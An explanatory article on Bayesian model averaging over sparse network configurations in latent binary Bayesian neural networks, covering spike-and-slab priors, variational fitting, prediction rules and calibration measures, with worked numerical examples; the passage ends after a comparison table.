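# Bayesian Model Averaging over Sparse Network Configurations Compared with Prediction from a Single Trained Network

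## Single networks, sparse configurations and calibrated predictions

Bayesian model averaging is a statistical method for making predictions when several models fit the same data about equally well. It assigns each model a probability based on the data, then averages all the models' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. In a neural network, the competing models can be different patterns of connections within one fixed layout, most of them sparse, meaning that most of the possible connections are switched off. Engineers ordinarily take the simpler approach of training one network and relying on its predictions alone. The choice matters most when people act on the probability attached to a prediction as well as on the prediction itself, such as when a doctor orders a second test because the first leaves room for doubt.

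### What training one network produces

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Each connection between two units therefore has its own weight. Hubin and Storvik (2024), in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks*, classify small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits with a network that has 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 400 and 600 units, and ten outputs (one per digit). This modest network has 784 × 400 + 400 × 600 + 600 × 10 = 559,600 connections, not counting the constants.

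The ten outputs are raw scores. The softmax function turns them into predicted class probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all ten exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. For a given picture, the probabilities might be 0.92 for a seven, 0.05 for a one and close to zero for each of the other digits. The largest probability is the confidence of the prediction.

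Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which raises the probability of the correct labels in the training data, usually with a penalty on large weights. This gives one fixed value per weight and hence one list of ten probabilities for any new picture. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, describes this as a bet on a single hypothesis. The bet is risky because 60,000 training pictures do not determine 559,600 weights, and very different settings can fit the training data well while disagreeing about new pictures. Wilson considers neglect of these alternatives a key reason why ordinary networks are overconfident, with top probabilities well above the rate at which the top class is correct. Experiments are needed to determine whether averaging cures this observed overconfidence.

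### Configurations and the average over them

A network can often do without most of its connections, but it is much less clear which ones to keep. Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, reach 97% accuracy on the same digit pictures with 935 weights, using a design that also feeds the inputs directly into later layers. To represent the possible choices, one gives each connection a switch that equals 1 when the connection is on and 0 when it is off, and multiplies its weight by that switch. A configuration, written γ, is the vector of these switch values. With three connections, there are eight configurations, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), and (1, 0, 1) keeps the first and third connections. Each additional connection doubles the number of configurations, because every existing one can continue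 with a 0 or a 1, so N connections give 2^N configurations. For the layout above, that number has more than 168,000 digits.

Bayesian inference spreads probability over this list. It begins with a prior p(w, γ), a distribution over weights w and configurations γ that the analyst fixes before seeing the data; the usual choice here is a spike-and-slab prior, which allows a weight to be exactly zero. The likelihood p(D | w, γ) is the probability that a network with those weights and switches gives to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights and configurations once the data are in:

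p(w, γ | D) = p(D | w, γ) p(w, γ) / p(D)

The denominator is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The posterior probability of a configuration alone is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, ∫ p(D | w, γ) p(w | γ) dw. This integral averages the likelihood over the prior on the weights, so a configuration that fits very well at one setting of the weights but poorly at most others may score lower than one that fits fairly well over a wide range.

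The prediction for a new input x then averages over everything unknown:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_γ ∫ p(y | x, w, γ) p(w, γ | D) dw

The sum runs over the 2^N configurations and the integral over the weights. Nobody can carry this out exactly for a network of useful size. Hubin and Storvik estimate it by the mean of R draws, where a draw is one configuration with one set of weights, sampled from an approximation to the posterior:

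p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/R) Σ_r p(y | x, w_r, γ_r)

All draws count equally in this mean because the sampling already produces probable configurations more often than improbable ones. If three draws assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to a seven, the averaged prediction is 0.7. Averaging the networks' weights instead of their probabilities would yield a fourth network, whose predictions could differ from 0.7.

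Hubin and Storvik use one draw or ten. Ten can be enough even though the number of possible configurations has 168,000 digits, because the sampling error depends on how much the draws disagree about a given picture, not on how many configurations exist. If the individual predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of ten independent draws has a standard error of about 0.06. Drawing from the right distribution is the harder problem.

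### Uncertain outcomes, weights and configurations

Doubt about a prediction can have several origins. A smudged digit may be a one or a seven even to somebody who knew the best possible network, and no amount of further training data would remove that doubt. The weights may be uncertain although the configuration is settled. And the configuration may be uncertain too. For a yes-or-no outcome, with p the probability of "yes" under a particular set of weights and switches, the law of total variance separates these contributions exactly:

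total variance = mean of p(1 − p) + mean variance of p within a configuration + variance of the configurations' mean predictions

Suppose two configurations, A and B, each have posterior probability one half, and each has two equally probable settings of the weights. The settings give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 under A, and 0.5 and 0.3 under B. The averaged prediction is 0.6, and the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of this, 0.19 comes from randomness in the outcome, 0.01 from uncertainty about the weights within each configuration, and 0.04 from uncertainty about the configuration. A user who had only the first setting of A would predict 0.9. Averaging over the weights of A gives 0.8, and averaging over both configurations gives 0.6. These numbers are invented so that the configuration matters. If A and B had both averaged 0.6, averaging over configurations as well as weights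 would have changed nothing, and the algebra does not determine which case is typical of real networks.

Uncertainty in the outcome is called aleatoric, and uncertainty that more data could reduce is called epistemic. "Model uncertainty" is used less consistently. Wilson notes its use for uncertainty about the weights, whereas Hubin and Storvik use it for uncertainty about the configuration. A reader who misses the difference will attribute the benefits of accounting for one kind of uncertainty to accounting for the other.

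Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as an extreme case of Bayesian model averaging, in which the posterior has all its mass on one point. This is a fair approximation if the true posterior is sharply peaked and predictions hardly vary across the peak, but a poor one if the data allow many good solutions with different predictions. Wilson and Izmailov consider the latter normal for modern networks. They also count deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, as an approximation to the Bayesian model average.

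### Calibration and abstention

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of all the predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

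ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total number. The table shows 100 invented predictions for a two-class problem, where confidence cannot fall below 0.5.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10 | 0.65 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
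| 0.7–0.8 | 10 | 0.75 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 20 | 0.85 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The top three rows contribute 0.1 × 0.05 each, the fourth 0.2 × 0.10 and the fifth 0.5 × 0.10, which gives an ECE of 0.085. The predictor is correct 77% of the time with a mean confidence of 84.5%, a difference of 7.5 points. The ECE is slightly larger because the predictor is underconfident in the lowest bin, and the ECE adds absolute gaps, so this gap does not offset the others. Different bin boundaries would give a somewhat different ECE for the same predictions.

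A poor predictor can have a low ECE. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100 and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every day. This amounts to predicting "dry" with confidence 0.7, which is correct on 70 days, so the ECE is zero. But the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain on 40 of the days, 24 of which are wet, and a 10% chance on the other 60, 6 of which are wet. Her ECE is also zero, but her forecasts are far more informative because they distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely.

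The negative log-likelihood (NLL) distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome, and lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.61 and the second 0.46. NLL also rises steeply with confident errors. A probability of 0.4 for the true outcome gives a loss of 0.92, while a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Because NLL depends on both calibration and how well the predictions distinguish between cases, we cannot tell from a change in NLL alone which of the two has changed. Høyheim and colleagues report it alongside ECE and accuracy, and a comparison between averaging and a single network needs all three.

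Stated probabilities also allow a predictor to abstain. Hubin and Storvik accept a classification only if the largest averaged class probability exceeds 95%, and record a "doubt" otherwise. The accuracy on the accepted cases means little without the number of cases accepted. In the table above, a threshold of 0.9 would raise accuracy from 77% to 86% but leave half the cases undecided. Using the same threshold for every method also treats them unequally, because an underconfident method rarely exceeds it and an overconfident one exceeds it too easily. Hubin and Storvik found both kinds among the competing methods, and suggest that the threshold may have to be adjusted to the method.

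### From regression to networks

Statisticians used the switches in regression before they were applied to neural networks. Regression predicts an outcome from a set of candidate variables, each of which may be in or out of the model, so p candidates give 2^p possible models. Fragoso and Louzada Neto (2015), in *Bayesian model averaging*, trace the combination of such models back to work by Roberts in 1965 and its Bayesian framework to Leamer in 1978. For a long time, the method was computationally practical only in special cases. Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, describe how Markov chain Monte Carlo made large sets of models manageable in the 1990s. The algorithms in this family move among the possible models and visit each in proportion to its posterior probability.

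Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, objected that analysts choose one model and then act as if it had generated the data, which makes their conclusions overconfident. In their examples, averaging improved predictions on new data. A discussant of the paper was less impressed by one example, a study that sorted liver disease patients by risk. The death rate in the high-risk group was 81% with averaging, 75% with stepwise selection of variables and 72% with the single most probable model, but each figure had a standard error of five or six percentage points, and averaging showed no advantage for the remaining patients. The discussant suggested, as a rule of thumb, that averaging helps when there are few observations relative to candidate variables. By that rule, averaging should help neural networks, which have more weights than training examples, but the rule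 comes from regression, where a coefficient has a stable meaning that a single weight in a network lacks.

Bayesian neural networks date from the 1990s. *Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks under Model and Parameter Uncertainty* (Hubin and Storvik, 2023) names Neal in 1992 and MacKay in 1995 among the founders. Work in that tradition put distributions on the weights but kept the pattern of connections fixed. In 2018, Polson and Ročková, and Hubin in his doctoral thesis, proposed priors with switches that turn individual connections on or off. *Combining model and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hubin and Storvik, 2019) then presented a procedure for fitting weights and switches together at scale.

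The gain from averaging over sparse configurations depends on the single network used for comparison. A random draw from the posterior is easy to beat, but a sparse network selected using the posterior is harder, such as the median probability model, which keeps every connection that is more likely on than off. A conventionally trained and carefully tuned network may also be harder to beat. Sampling only the weights of a fixed configuration is already a form of averaging, so only the further improvement from varying the configuration as well comes from averaging over configurations. Hubin and Storvik make it possible to measure this improvement by sampling or fixing the switches that turn connections on or off, and sampling or fixing the weights, within the same fitted posterior.

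## How a posterior over sparse configurations is fitted and sampled

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over 2^559,600 configurations, so Hubin and Storvik draw configurations from a simpler distribution, whose settings they tune to bring it as close to the posterior as its form allows. This method, called variational inference, turns a sampling problem into an optimisation problem, which neural network software already handles well. They call the resulting model a latent binary Bayesian neural network (LBBNN) because each weight has a hidden zero-or-one switch.

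### The prior and the family of approximations

The LBBNN starts from a spike-and-slab prior on each weight. In its simplest form, which Hubin and Storvik give in the 2023 version of their work, the prior is a recipe with two steps:

γ = 1 with probability ψ, otherwise γ = 0

w ~ Normal(0, s²) if γ = 1, and w = 0 if γ = 0

The "spike" is the lump of probability at exactly zero, and the "slab" is the spread-out normal distribution. The zero-or-one variable has a Bernoulli distribution, and ψ is the prior inclusion probability. The prior treats all connections as independent. The 2024 version uses a t-distribution for the slab, which has heavier tails and so penalises large weights less. It also estimates ψ and the slab's width from the data, separately for each layer, during at most the first 20 passes through the training set, and then holds them fixed.

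The analyst chooses ψ, the prior probability that a connection is on, according to how sparse they expect the network to be. Hubin and Storvik used e^−2, or about 0.135, in their 2019 version. Høyheim and colleagues use 0.01 for the digit pictures. With ψ = 0.1, the expected number of connections that are on under the prior is about 56,000 out of 559,600.

The approximation q has the same form as the prior, but each connection has its own inclusion probability α, mean μ and standard deviation σ. To draw from q, one turns each connection's switch on with probability α, then draws the weight from Normal(μ, σ²) if the switch is on and sets it to zero if it is off. The draws for different connections are independent, which makes this a mean-field approximation. After training, α estimates the connection's posterior inclusion probability. The 559,600 connections have 1,678,800 parameters in total,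 three times as many as in an ordinary network.

### The evidence lower bound

Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q || p), which is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It equals zero if the two distributions are the same and is positive otherwise. The divergence from q to the posterior contains the unknown constant p(D), but Bayes' theorem allows one to separate it out:

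log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q(w, γ) || p(w, γ | D))

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w, γ)] − KL(q(w, γ) || p(w, γ))

The left side does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers q's divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO is called the "evidence lower bound" because it can never exceed log p(D), the log of the evidence. Its first term is higher when draws from q fit the training labels better, and its second term reduces the ELBO as q moves away from the prior.

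With a normal slab, the penalty is a sum with one term per connection:

α × [C + log(α/ψ)] + (1 − α) × log((1 − α)/(1 − ψ))

C = log(s/σ) − 1/2 + (σ² + μ²)/(2s²)

Take a connection with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 under a prior with s = 1 and ψ = 0.1. Then C is 2.32. The penalty is 3.84 if α is 0.9 and only 0.23 if α is 0.1, so the connection has to improve the fit considerably to stay on. One can work out by how much. Let G be the amount by which switching the connection on raises the expected log-likelihood of all the training labels together. Setting the derivative of the ELBO with respect to α to zero, with everything else fixed, gives

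log(α/(1 − α)) = log(ψ/(1 − ψ)) + G − C

The inclusion probability therefore passes 0.5 when G passes 4.5, and it is 0.1 at G = 2.3 and 0.9 at G = 6.7. Because G is a sum over 60,000 pictures, this range of uncertainty is narrow. A connection that helps slightly on most pictures is almost certainly on, and one that does not help is almost certainly off. Averaging over configurations can only matter through the connections whose inclusion is uncertain. The range also depends on the prior. With the prior that Høyheim and colleagues use for their mean-field network on the digit pictures, ψ = 0.01 and s = 15, the same connection needs a G of 7.5 to reach an inclusion probability of 0.5.

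### Why the switches need a relaxation

Gradient training requires the derivative of the objective with respect to each trained parameter. For the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a weight, the reparametrization trick makes this straightforward. The trick is to write the sampled weight as w = μ + σε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so that for a given ε the weight varies smoothly with μ and σ.

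The trick fails for a switch. One can draw a switch by drawing a number ν uniformly between 0 and 1 and turning the switch on if ν is below α. If ν = 0.5, raising α from 0.9 to 0.91 leaves the switch on. The drawn value changes only when α crosses ν, where it jumps. Its slope with respect to α is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't be used to adjust α to fit the data.

Hubin and Storvik replace the switch during training with a soft switch that can take any value between 0 and 1:

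γ̃ = sigmoid((logit(α) − logit(ν)) / δ)

Here logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), is its inverse. The soft switch follows the Concrete distribution, a continuous relaxation of the Bernoulli distribution, with temperature δ. With α = 0.9 and ν = 0.95, a binary switch would be off, while the soft switch is 0.32 at a temperature of 1, 0.18 at 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.2. At every temperature, the soft switch exceeds one half exactly when ν is below α, which happens with probability α.

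A low temperature brings the soft switches close to true ones, but their slope is then almost zero for most draws and very steep for a few, which makes the gradient noisy. A high temperature gives smooth gradients, but for a network whose connections are partly on, which is not the model the analyst wants. Hubin and Storvik prove that their gradient estimate is correct on average for the relaxed objective at any positive δ, but this does not make it correct on average for the original objective. They return to true switches after training, so a network whose fit depended on partly open connections may behave differently at prediction time.

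One training step on the digit pictures then runs as follows.

1. Pick 100 of the 60,000 training pictures at random.
2. Draw one ν and one ε for every connection, and compute the soft switch and the weight from them.
3. Run the 100 pictures through the network and add up the log-probabilities of the correct labels. Multiply the sum by 600 to stand for the full training set.
4. Subtract an estimate of the KL penalty, computed from the same draw.
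5. Compute the slopes with respect to μ, σ and α by backpropagation, the standard procedure for ordinary networks, and move each setting a small step uphill.

The optimiser adjusts ρ and ω, which can take any value, because σ = log(1 + e^ρ) is always positive and α = 1/(1 + e^−ω) always lies between 0 and 1. Hubin and Storvik repeat the step for 250 passes through the data, or 150,000 steps. They need only one draw per step because the errors of successive draws largely cancel over so many steps.

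### Sampling a neuron's summed input

Every step of this procedure draws two random numbers for each of the 559,600 connections. Skaaret-Lund, Storvik and Hubin (2023), in *Sparsifying Bayesian neural networks with latent binary variables and normalizing flows*, avoid most of that work. A neuron responds only to the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by its switch and weight, so it is enough to draw the sum. If o_i is the value arriving over connection i, the summed input h has

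mean of h = μ_b + Σ o_i α_i μ_i

variance of h = σ_b² + Σ o_i² α_i (σ_i² + (1 − α_i) μ_i²)

where μ_b and σ_b² belong to the neuron's constant, which has no switch. The variance formula follows from two averages. The product γw has mean αμ, and its square has mean α(σ² + μ²), because the square is zero whenever the switch is off. Subtracting the square of the mean, α²μ², leaves α(σ² + (1 − α)μ²). The σ² part reflects doubt about the weight, and the (1 − α)μ² part reflects doubt about the switch.

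Skaaret-Lund and colleagues then draw h from a normal distribution with this mean and variance, which takes 400 + 600 + 10 = 1,010 random numbers per picture. This method doesn't need soft switches, because the mean and variance of h are smooth functions of α and the gradient reaches α through them. It also makes the gradient less noisy. Kingma and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for networks without switches and called it the local reparametrization trick.

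The sum is not exactly normal, since each term has a lump of probability at zero. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues justify the normal approximation with the central limit theorem, under which a sum of many independent terms is close to normal if none of them dominates. They also checked on samples that the two ways of drawing h give similar distributions. The argument is weakest for neurons with only a few connections that are likely to be on, which training is designed to produce. Drawing h directly also does not determine which connections are on, so it yields no sparse network. For prediction, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues draw the switches and weights themselves. Direct sampling of h has since become the usual training method. It is built into *LBBNN*, an R package by Skaaret-Lund, Hubin and Høyheim (2026) that lets users choose between the mean-field approximation and a more flexible one.

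### What the mean-field approximation ignores

Suppose two pixels always have the same value, and a neuron needs one of them but not both. The true posterior then puts probability one half on each of the configurations (1, 0) and (0, 1). A mean-field approximation cannot represent this because it draws each inclusion independently. If it set both inclusion probabilities to 0.5, a quarter of its draws would include both connections and another quarter would include neither. The KL divergence heavily penalises draws that the posterior almost rules out, so the fit sets α near 1 for one connection and near 0 for the other. The random start determines which connection it keeps. The fitted α values therefore make the configuration look almost certain, even though both true inclusion probabilities are one half.

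Hidden neurons raise the same problem on a larger scale. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, leaves the network's predictions unchanged, and the prior treats the neurons of a layer alike. The exact posterior therefore gives the connections from one pixel to all 400 neurons of the first hidden layer the same inclusion probability. In a fitted network these probabilities differ, because the approximation has converged to one of the many equivalent arrangements. This does not by itself make predictions worse, but a fitted α describes a connection's role within one solution and does not estimate its inclusion probability over the whole posterior.

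Hubin and Storvik acknowledge that the mean-field approximation is crude and that conclusions based on it can be misleading. They tried letting the switches depend on each other by giving each layer's inclusion probabilities a joint normal distribution on the logit scale. This was slower and did not predict better, and they advise against it.

Skaaret-Lund and colleagues model dependence between the weights instead. They give each neuron i in the previous layer a random multiplier z_i, and draw the weights leaving that neuron from Normal(z_i μ_ij, σ_ij²) when their switches are on. A large z_i scales up the means of all these weights together. If z_1 tends to be small when z_2 is large, the approximation can also express a trade-off between the two inputs in the duplicate-pixel example. Louizos and Welling introduced this idea for dense networks in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational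 Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017). The network above has 559,600 weights but needs only 784 + 400 + 600 = 1,784 multipliers, so a flexible distribution is computationally practical for the multipliers but not for the weights.

That flexible distribution is a normalizing flow. It begins with a random vector z_0 from a simple distribution and passes it through a chain of invertible transformations. Each transformation stretches or squeezes the space, and the density changes by a known factor at every step:

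log q(z_K) = log q(z_0) − Σ_k log |det(∂z_k/∂z_{k−1})|

Skaaret-Lund and colleagues use two transformations per flow. Each computes a weighted average of the old vector and a new one, z_k = κ ⊙ z_{k−1} + (1 − κ) ⊙ m, where ⊙ multiplies element by element and a small neural network supplies κ and m. The network is restricted so that each element of κ and m depends only on earlier elements of z_{k−1}. The Jacobian determinant is then the product of the κ values, which takes little computation.

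The multipliers make the ELBO harder to compute because its penalty requires the density of the weights and switches with z averaged out, and that average cannot be computed exactly. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues introduce a second learned distribution, r(z | w, γ), which approximates the distribution of the multipliers given the weights and switches. Training then maximises a looser lower bound than the ELBO for the same q. Only experiments can show whether the richer family makes up for the looser bound. The switches also remain independent of each other, so although the flow can shrink a redundant weight, it cannot turn that weight's switch off in response to another switch.

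To test whether a known configuration could be recovered, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues simulated 2,000 observations with 20 strongly correlated variables, only some of which influenced the outcome. They fitted a logistic regression, which is a network with a single neuron, 100 times on the same data and counted a variable as selected if its inclusion probability exceeded 0.5.

| Method | Relevant variables selected | Irrelevant variables selected |
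|---|---|---|
| Mean-field, older algorithm of Carbonetto and Stephens | 68% | 12.5% |
| Mean-field, sampling the summed input | 84% | 8.4% |
| Flow | 97% | 7.4% |

The flow selected far more of the relevant variables, as one would expect if dependence matters. But the two mean-field methods differ by 16 percentage points despite using the same family of approximations, so the optimisation algorithm matters too. All the fits use one simulated data set, so they show how much the results vary between runs but not between data sets. The clearer separation of relevant from irrelevant variables does not necessarily improve predictions, because correlated variables can substitute for each other.

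### Where training starts

The fitted approximation to the posterior can depend on the initial inclusion probabilities, although the exact posterior does not. Høyheim and colleagues liken starting with nearly all connections on to backward selection in regression, which removes variables from a full model, and starting with nearly all connections off to forward selection, which adds variables to an empty model. Starting with nearly all connections on often gives somewhat better predictions but a denser network.

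Part of the reason is the formula for the mean of h. A unit change in μ_i changes that mean by o_i α_i, so a connection with α = 0.001 passes on only a thousandth of the signal it would if it were certainly on. Its weight is therefore unlikely to become useful, and until it does, nothing in the data pushes α up. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps for each parameter separately, which offsets part of this effect but also magnifies the noise.

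Høyheim and colleagues tested how the initial inclusion probabilities affect the result, using a network with 43,809 possible weights. The network had to predict the number of rings in the shell of an abalone, which indicate the shellfish's age. They varied the range of initial probabilities from 0.001–0.01 to 0.99–0.999 and kept the prior the same. With the mean-field approximation, a denser start gave better predictions and a larger final network. With flows there was no clear pattern. The sparsest start led to the densest final network, while the best predictions came from a start between 0.5 and 0.75. They trained only one network for each range, so chance may account for some of these differences. Still, when a user reports that a network needs only a certain share of its connections, that share partly reflects how the training began. In their main experiments, Høyheim and colleagues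 used starting values above 0.99 for the digit pictures, but below 0.01 for the connections between hidden neurons for a small breast cancer data set.

### Dropout and Markov chain Monte Carlo

Many engineers already use dropout to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. At each training step, the software switches off a random share of the units or weights, say half, and trains the rest. This resembles the LBBNN closely enough that Hubin and Storvik describe their inclusion probabilities as a special case of dropout rates. Unlike in the LBBNN, however, the user of ordinary dropout sets the rate by hand, the switches have no prior, and the final network is dense. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, continues to drop connections at prediction time and averages the predictions of the resulting sparse networks. The chosen rate determines how often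 each network is sampled, and the data do not affect which connections stay.

Concrete dropout (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) learns the dropout rate from the data, using the same soft switch that Hubin and Storvik later adopted, but it learns only one rate for a whole layer. If that rate is 0.3, every connection in the layer has an inclusion probability of 0.7, so a rule that keeps connections with probabilities above 0.5 keeps all of them. At a rate of 0.6, the rule would keep none. Hubin and Storvik point out that Concrete dropout therefore cannot select a configuration. It can still estimate the uncertainty of predictions, which makes it a useful comparison for testing whether individual inclusion probabilities improve the averaged predictions.

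Markov chain Monte Carlo needs no approximating family, and its draws come from the posterior itself if the chain runs long enough. Hubin had earlier used such methods on a related class of models that includes Bayesian neural networks, but they did not scale to large data sets. Hubin and Storvik judged the computation infeasible for the digit network, so they could not check their approximation against the true posterior.

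*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) applies a different kind of sampler to the same prior. The sampler moves the weights along straight lines that change direction at random moments. When a weight reaches zero, it "sticks" there for a random time, set so that the long-run share of time spent at zero equals the posterior probability that the connection is off. For comparison, the paper fits an LBBNN with the same spike-and-slab prior, using relaxation temperatures of 0.5 for one-dimensional data and 0.2 for real tabular data. Because the prior is the same, differences in the results must come from how each method approximates the posterior. However, both methods start from the same single best-fitting set of weights, so both may miss solutions far from it.

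### Four ways to predict

Hubin and Storvik describe four rules for making predictions from a fitted LBBNN, all of which use the same fitted values of α, μ and σ.

| Rule | Switches | Weights | Runs of the network per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full averaging | drawn with probability α | drawn from Normal(μ, σ²) | one per draw |
| Posterior mean network | all on | fixed at αμ | one |
| Median probability model, sampled weights | on if α > 0.5 | drawn from Normal(μ, σ²) | one per draw |
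| Median probability model, mean weights | on if α > 0.5 | fixed at μ | one |

Full averaging takes the mean prediction of several draws from q. The user must store all three numbers for every connection, because any connection may be on in the next draw. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues average 100 draws, while Hubin and Storvik average 10. The posterior mean network needs no sampling, but it is dense because a connection with α = 0.01 stays in the network with one hundredth of its weight. The median probability model takes its name from regression, where it has an optimality property under certain conditions. With each weight fixed at its mean, it is an ordinary sparse network. Hubin and Storvik also let the user fix the selected configuration and train its weights for another 50 passes.

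The median probability model has two versions, which differ only in how they treat the weights. The version with sampled weights differs from full averaging only in how it treats the switches.

A single neuron can show how the rules differ. It has two inputs, both equal to 1, no bias term, and a logistic output, 1/(1 + e^−h), which we can read as the probability of "yes". The two weights have inclusion probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and each has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is on. Each weight can be on or off, so there are four configurations.

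| Configuration | Probability | Mean of h | Variance of h | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.871 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.871 |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.977 |

Under full averaging, the mean of h is 0.82 × 2 + 0.09 × 4 = 2.0. The variance formula gives 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.1 × 4) = 0.585 for the first connection and 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.9 × 4) = 0.385 for the second, for a total of 0.97. Uncertainty about the weights within each configuration contributes 0.25 of this total, and uncertainty about the configuration contributes 0.72. The average output is 0.09 × 0.500 + 0.82 × 0.871 + 0.09 × 0.977, or about 0.85.

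The posterior mean network has weights of 1.8 and 0.2, so h is fixed at 2.0 and the output is 0.88. The median probability model keeps only the first connection. When its weight is sampled, h has mean 2.0 and variance 0.25, and the average output is 0.87. When its weight is set to the mean, h is again fixed at 2.0 and the output is 0.88.

| Rule | Mean of h | Variance of h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
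| Full averaging | 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Median probability model, sampled weights | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Median probability model, mean weights | 2.0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Posterior mean network | 2.0 | 0 | 0.88 |

The mean of h is always 2.0, but the outputs differ because the logistic curve flattens towards 1. Raising h from 2 to 4 increases the output from 0.88 to 0.98, while lowering it to 0 reduces the output to 0.50, so spreading h around 2 lowers the average output. Uncertainty about the weights accounts for about 0.01 of the total drop, and uncertainty about the configuration for about 0.024. All four rules still predict "yes", so they have the same accuracy on this case but different negative log-likelihoods.

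We can use the same neuron to check the method of sampling the summed input directly. When h is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and variance 0.97, the neuron's average output is 0.846, compared with 0.847 over the four configurations. The averages are close even though the true distribution gives h a 9% probability of being exactly zero, which no normal distribution can reproduce.

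The means in this example are equal only because of the numbers chosen. If a neuron instead has 100 inputs equal to 1, each with an inclusion probability of 0.1 and a weight of 0.2 when on, full averaging and the posterior mean network both give h a mean of 2.0. The median probability model discards all 100 connections and leaves h at zero, so the output is 0.50 instead of about 0.88. When evidence is spread thinly over many connections, the median rule changes the central prediction as well as its uncertainty, and further training of the selected configuration cannot restore the removed connections.

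## Mathematical arguments about when averaging helps

The single neuron above gives "yes" a probability of 0.85 under full averaging and 0.88 under the median probability model with mean weights. The median probability model has the lower log loss if the answer is yes (0.13 against 0.16), and full averaging has the lower log loss if the answer is no (1.90 against 2.12). Over many such cases, full averaging has the lower average log loss only if "yes" is correct less than about 86.5% of the time. Several theorems bear on which rule should do better, but a neural network may not meet their assumptions.

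### Jensen's inequality

The NLL averages the log loss, −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the true class. Suppose R draws give the true class the probabilities p_1 to p_R, with mean m. The curve −log p is convex, so it never falls below any of its tangent lines. The tangent at m gives, for every r,

−log p_r ≥ −log m − (p_r − m)/m

Now average both sides over the R draws. The last term disappears because the differences p_r − m add up to zero, which leaves Jensen's inequality for the logarithm:

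−log m ≤ (1/R) Σ_r (−log p_r)

If three networks assign the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, their log losses are 0.105, 0.511 and 1.609, with a mean of 0.742. The averaged probability is 0.567, and its log loss is 0.568, which is 0.174 lower than the mean loss of the individual networks. The first network alone would still have done better, with a loss of 0.105.

Jensen's inequality holds for every test case, and therefore for the NLL on any test set. It holds wherever the networks came from, even if they were drawn from a poor approximation to the posterior. The reduction in loss from averaging is zero if the members agree and grows as they disagree more. But this reduction is relative to the members' mean loss. A carefully tuned single trained network is not a typical draw from the posterior, so the inequality does not show whether the average predicts better than that network.

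The average can beat its best member if the members fail on different cases. Suppose network A gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on half the cases and 0.2 on the other half, and network B does the reverse. Each has an NLL of 0.857, while their equal average gives 0.55 every time and has an NLL of 0.598. With R equally weighted members, the average's probability for the true class, m, is at least 1/R times the best member's, so its loss on any case is at most log R higher than the best member's. For ten draws, log R is 2.30, which is also the loss from guessing uniformly among ten digits, so the bound is weak.

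Accuracy and ECE have no guarantee of this kind. The two rain forecasters in the first section were both perfectly calibrated. Averaging their probabilities gives a 45% chance of rain on 40 days, of which 24 (60%) are wet, and a 20% chance on the other 60 days, of which 6 (10%) are wet.

| Forecast | NLL | ECE | Days classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster (always 30%) | 0.61 | 0 | 70 |
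| Second forecaster (60% or 10%) | 0.46 | 0 | 78 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.12 | 70 |

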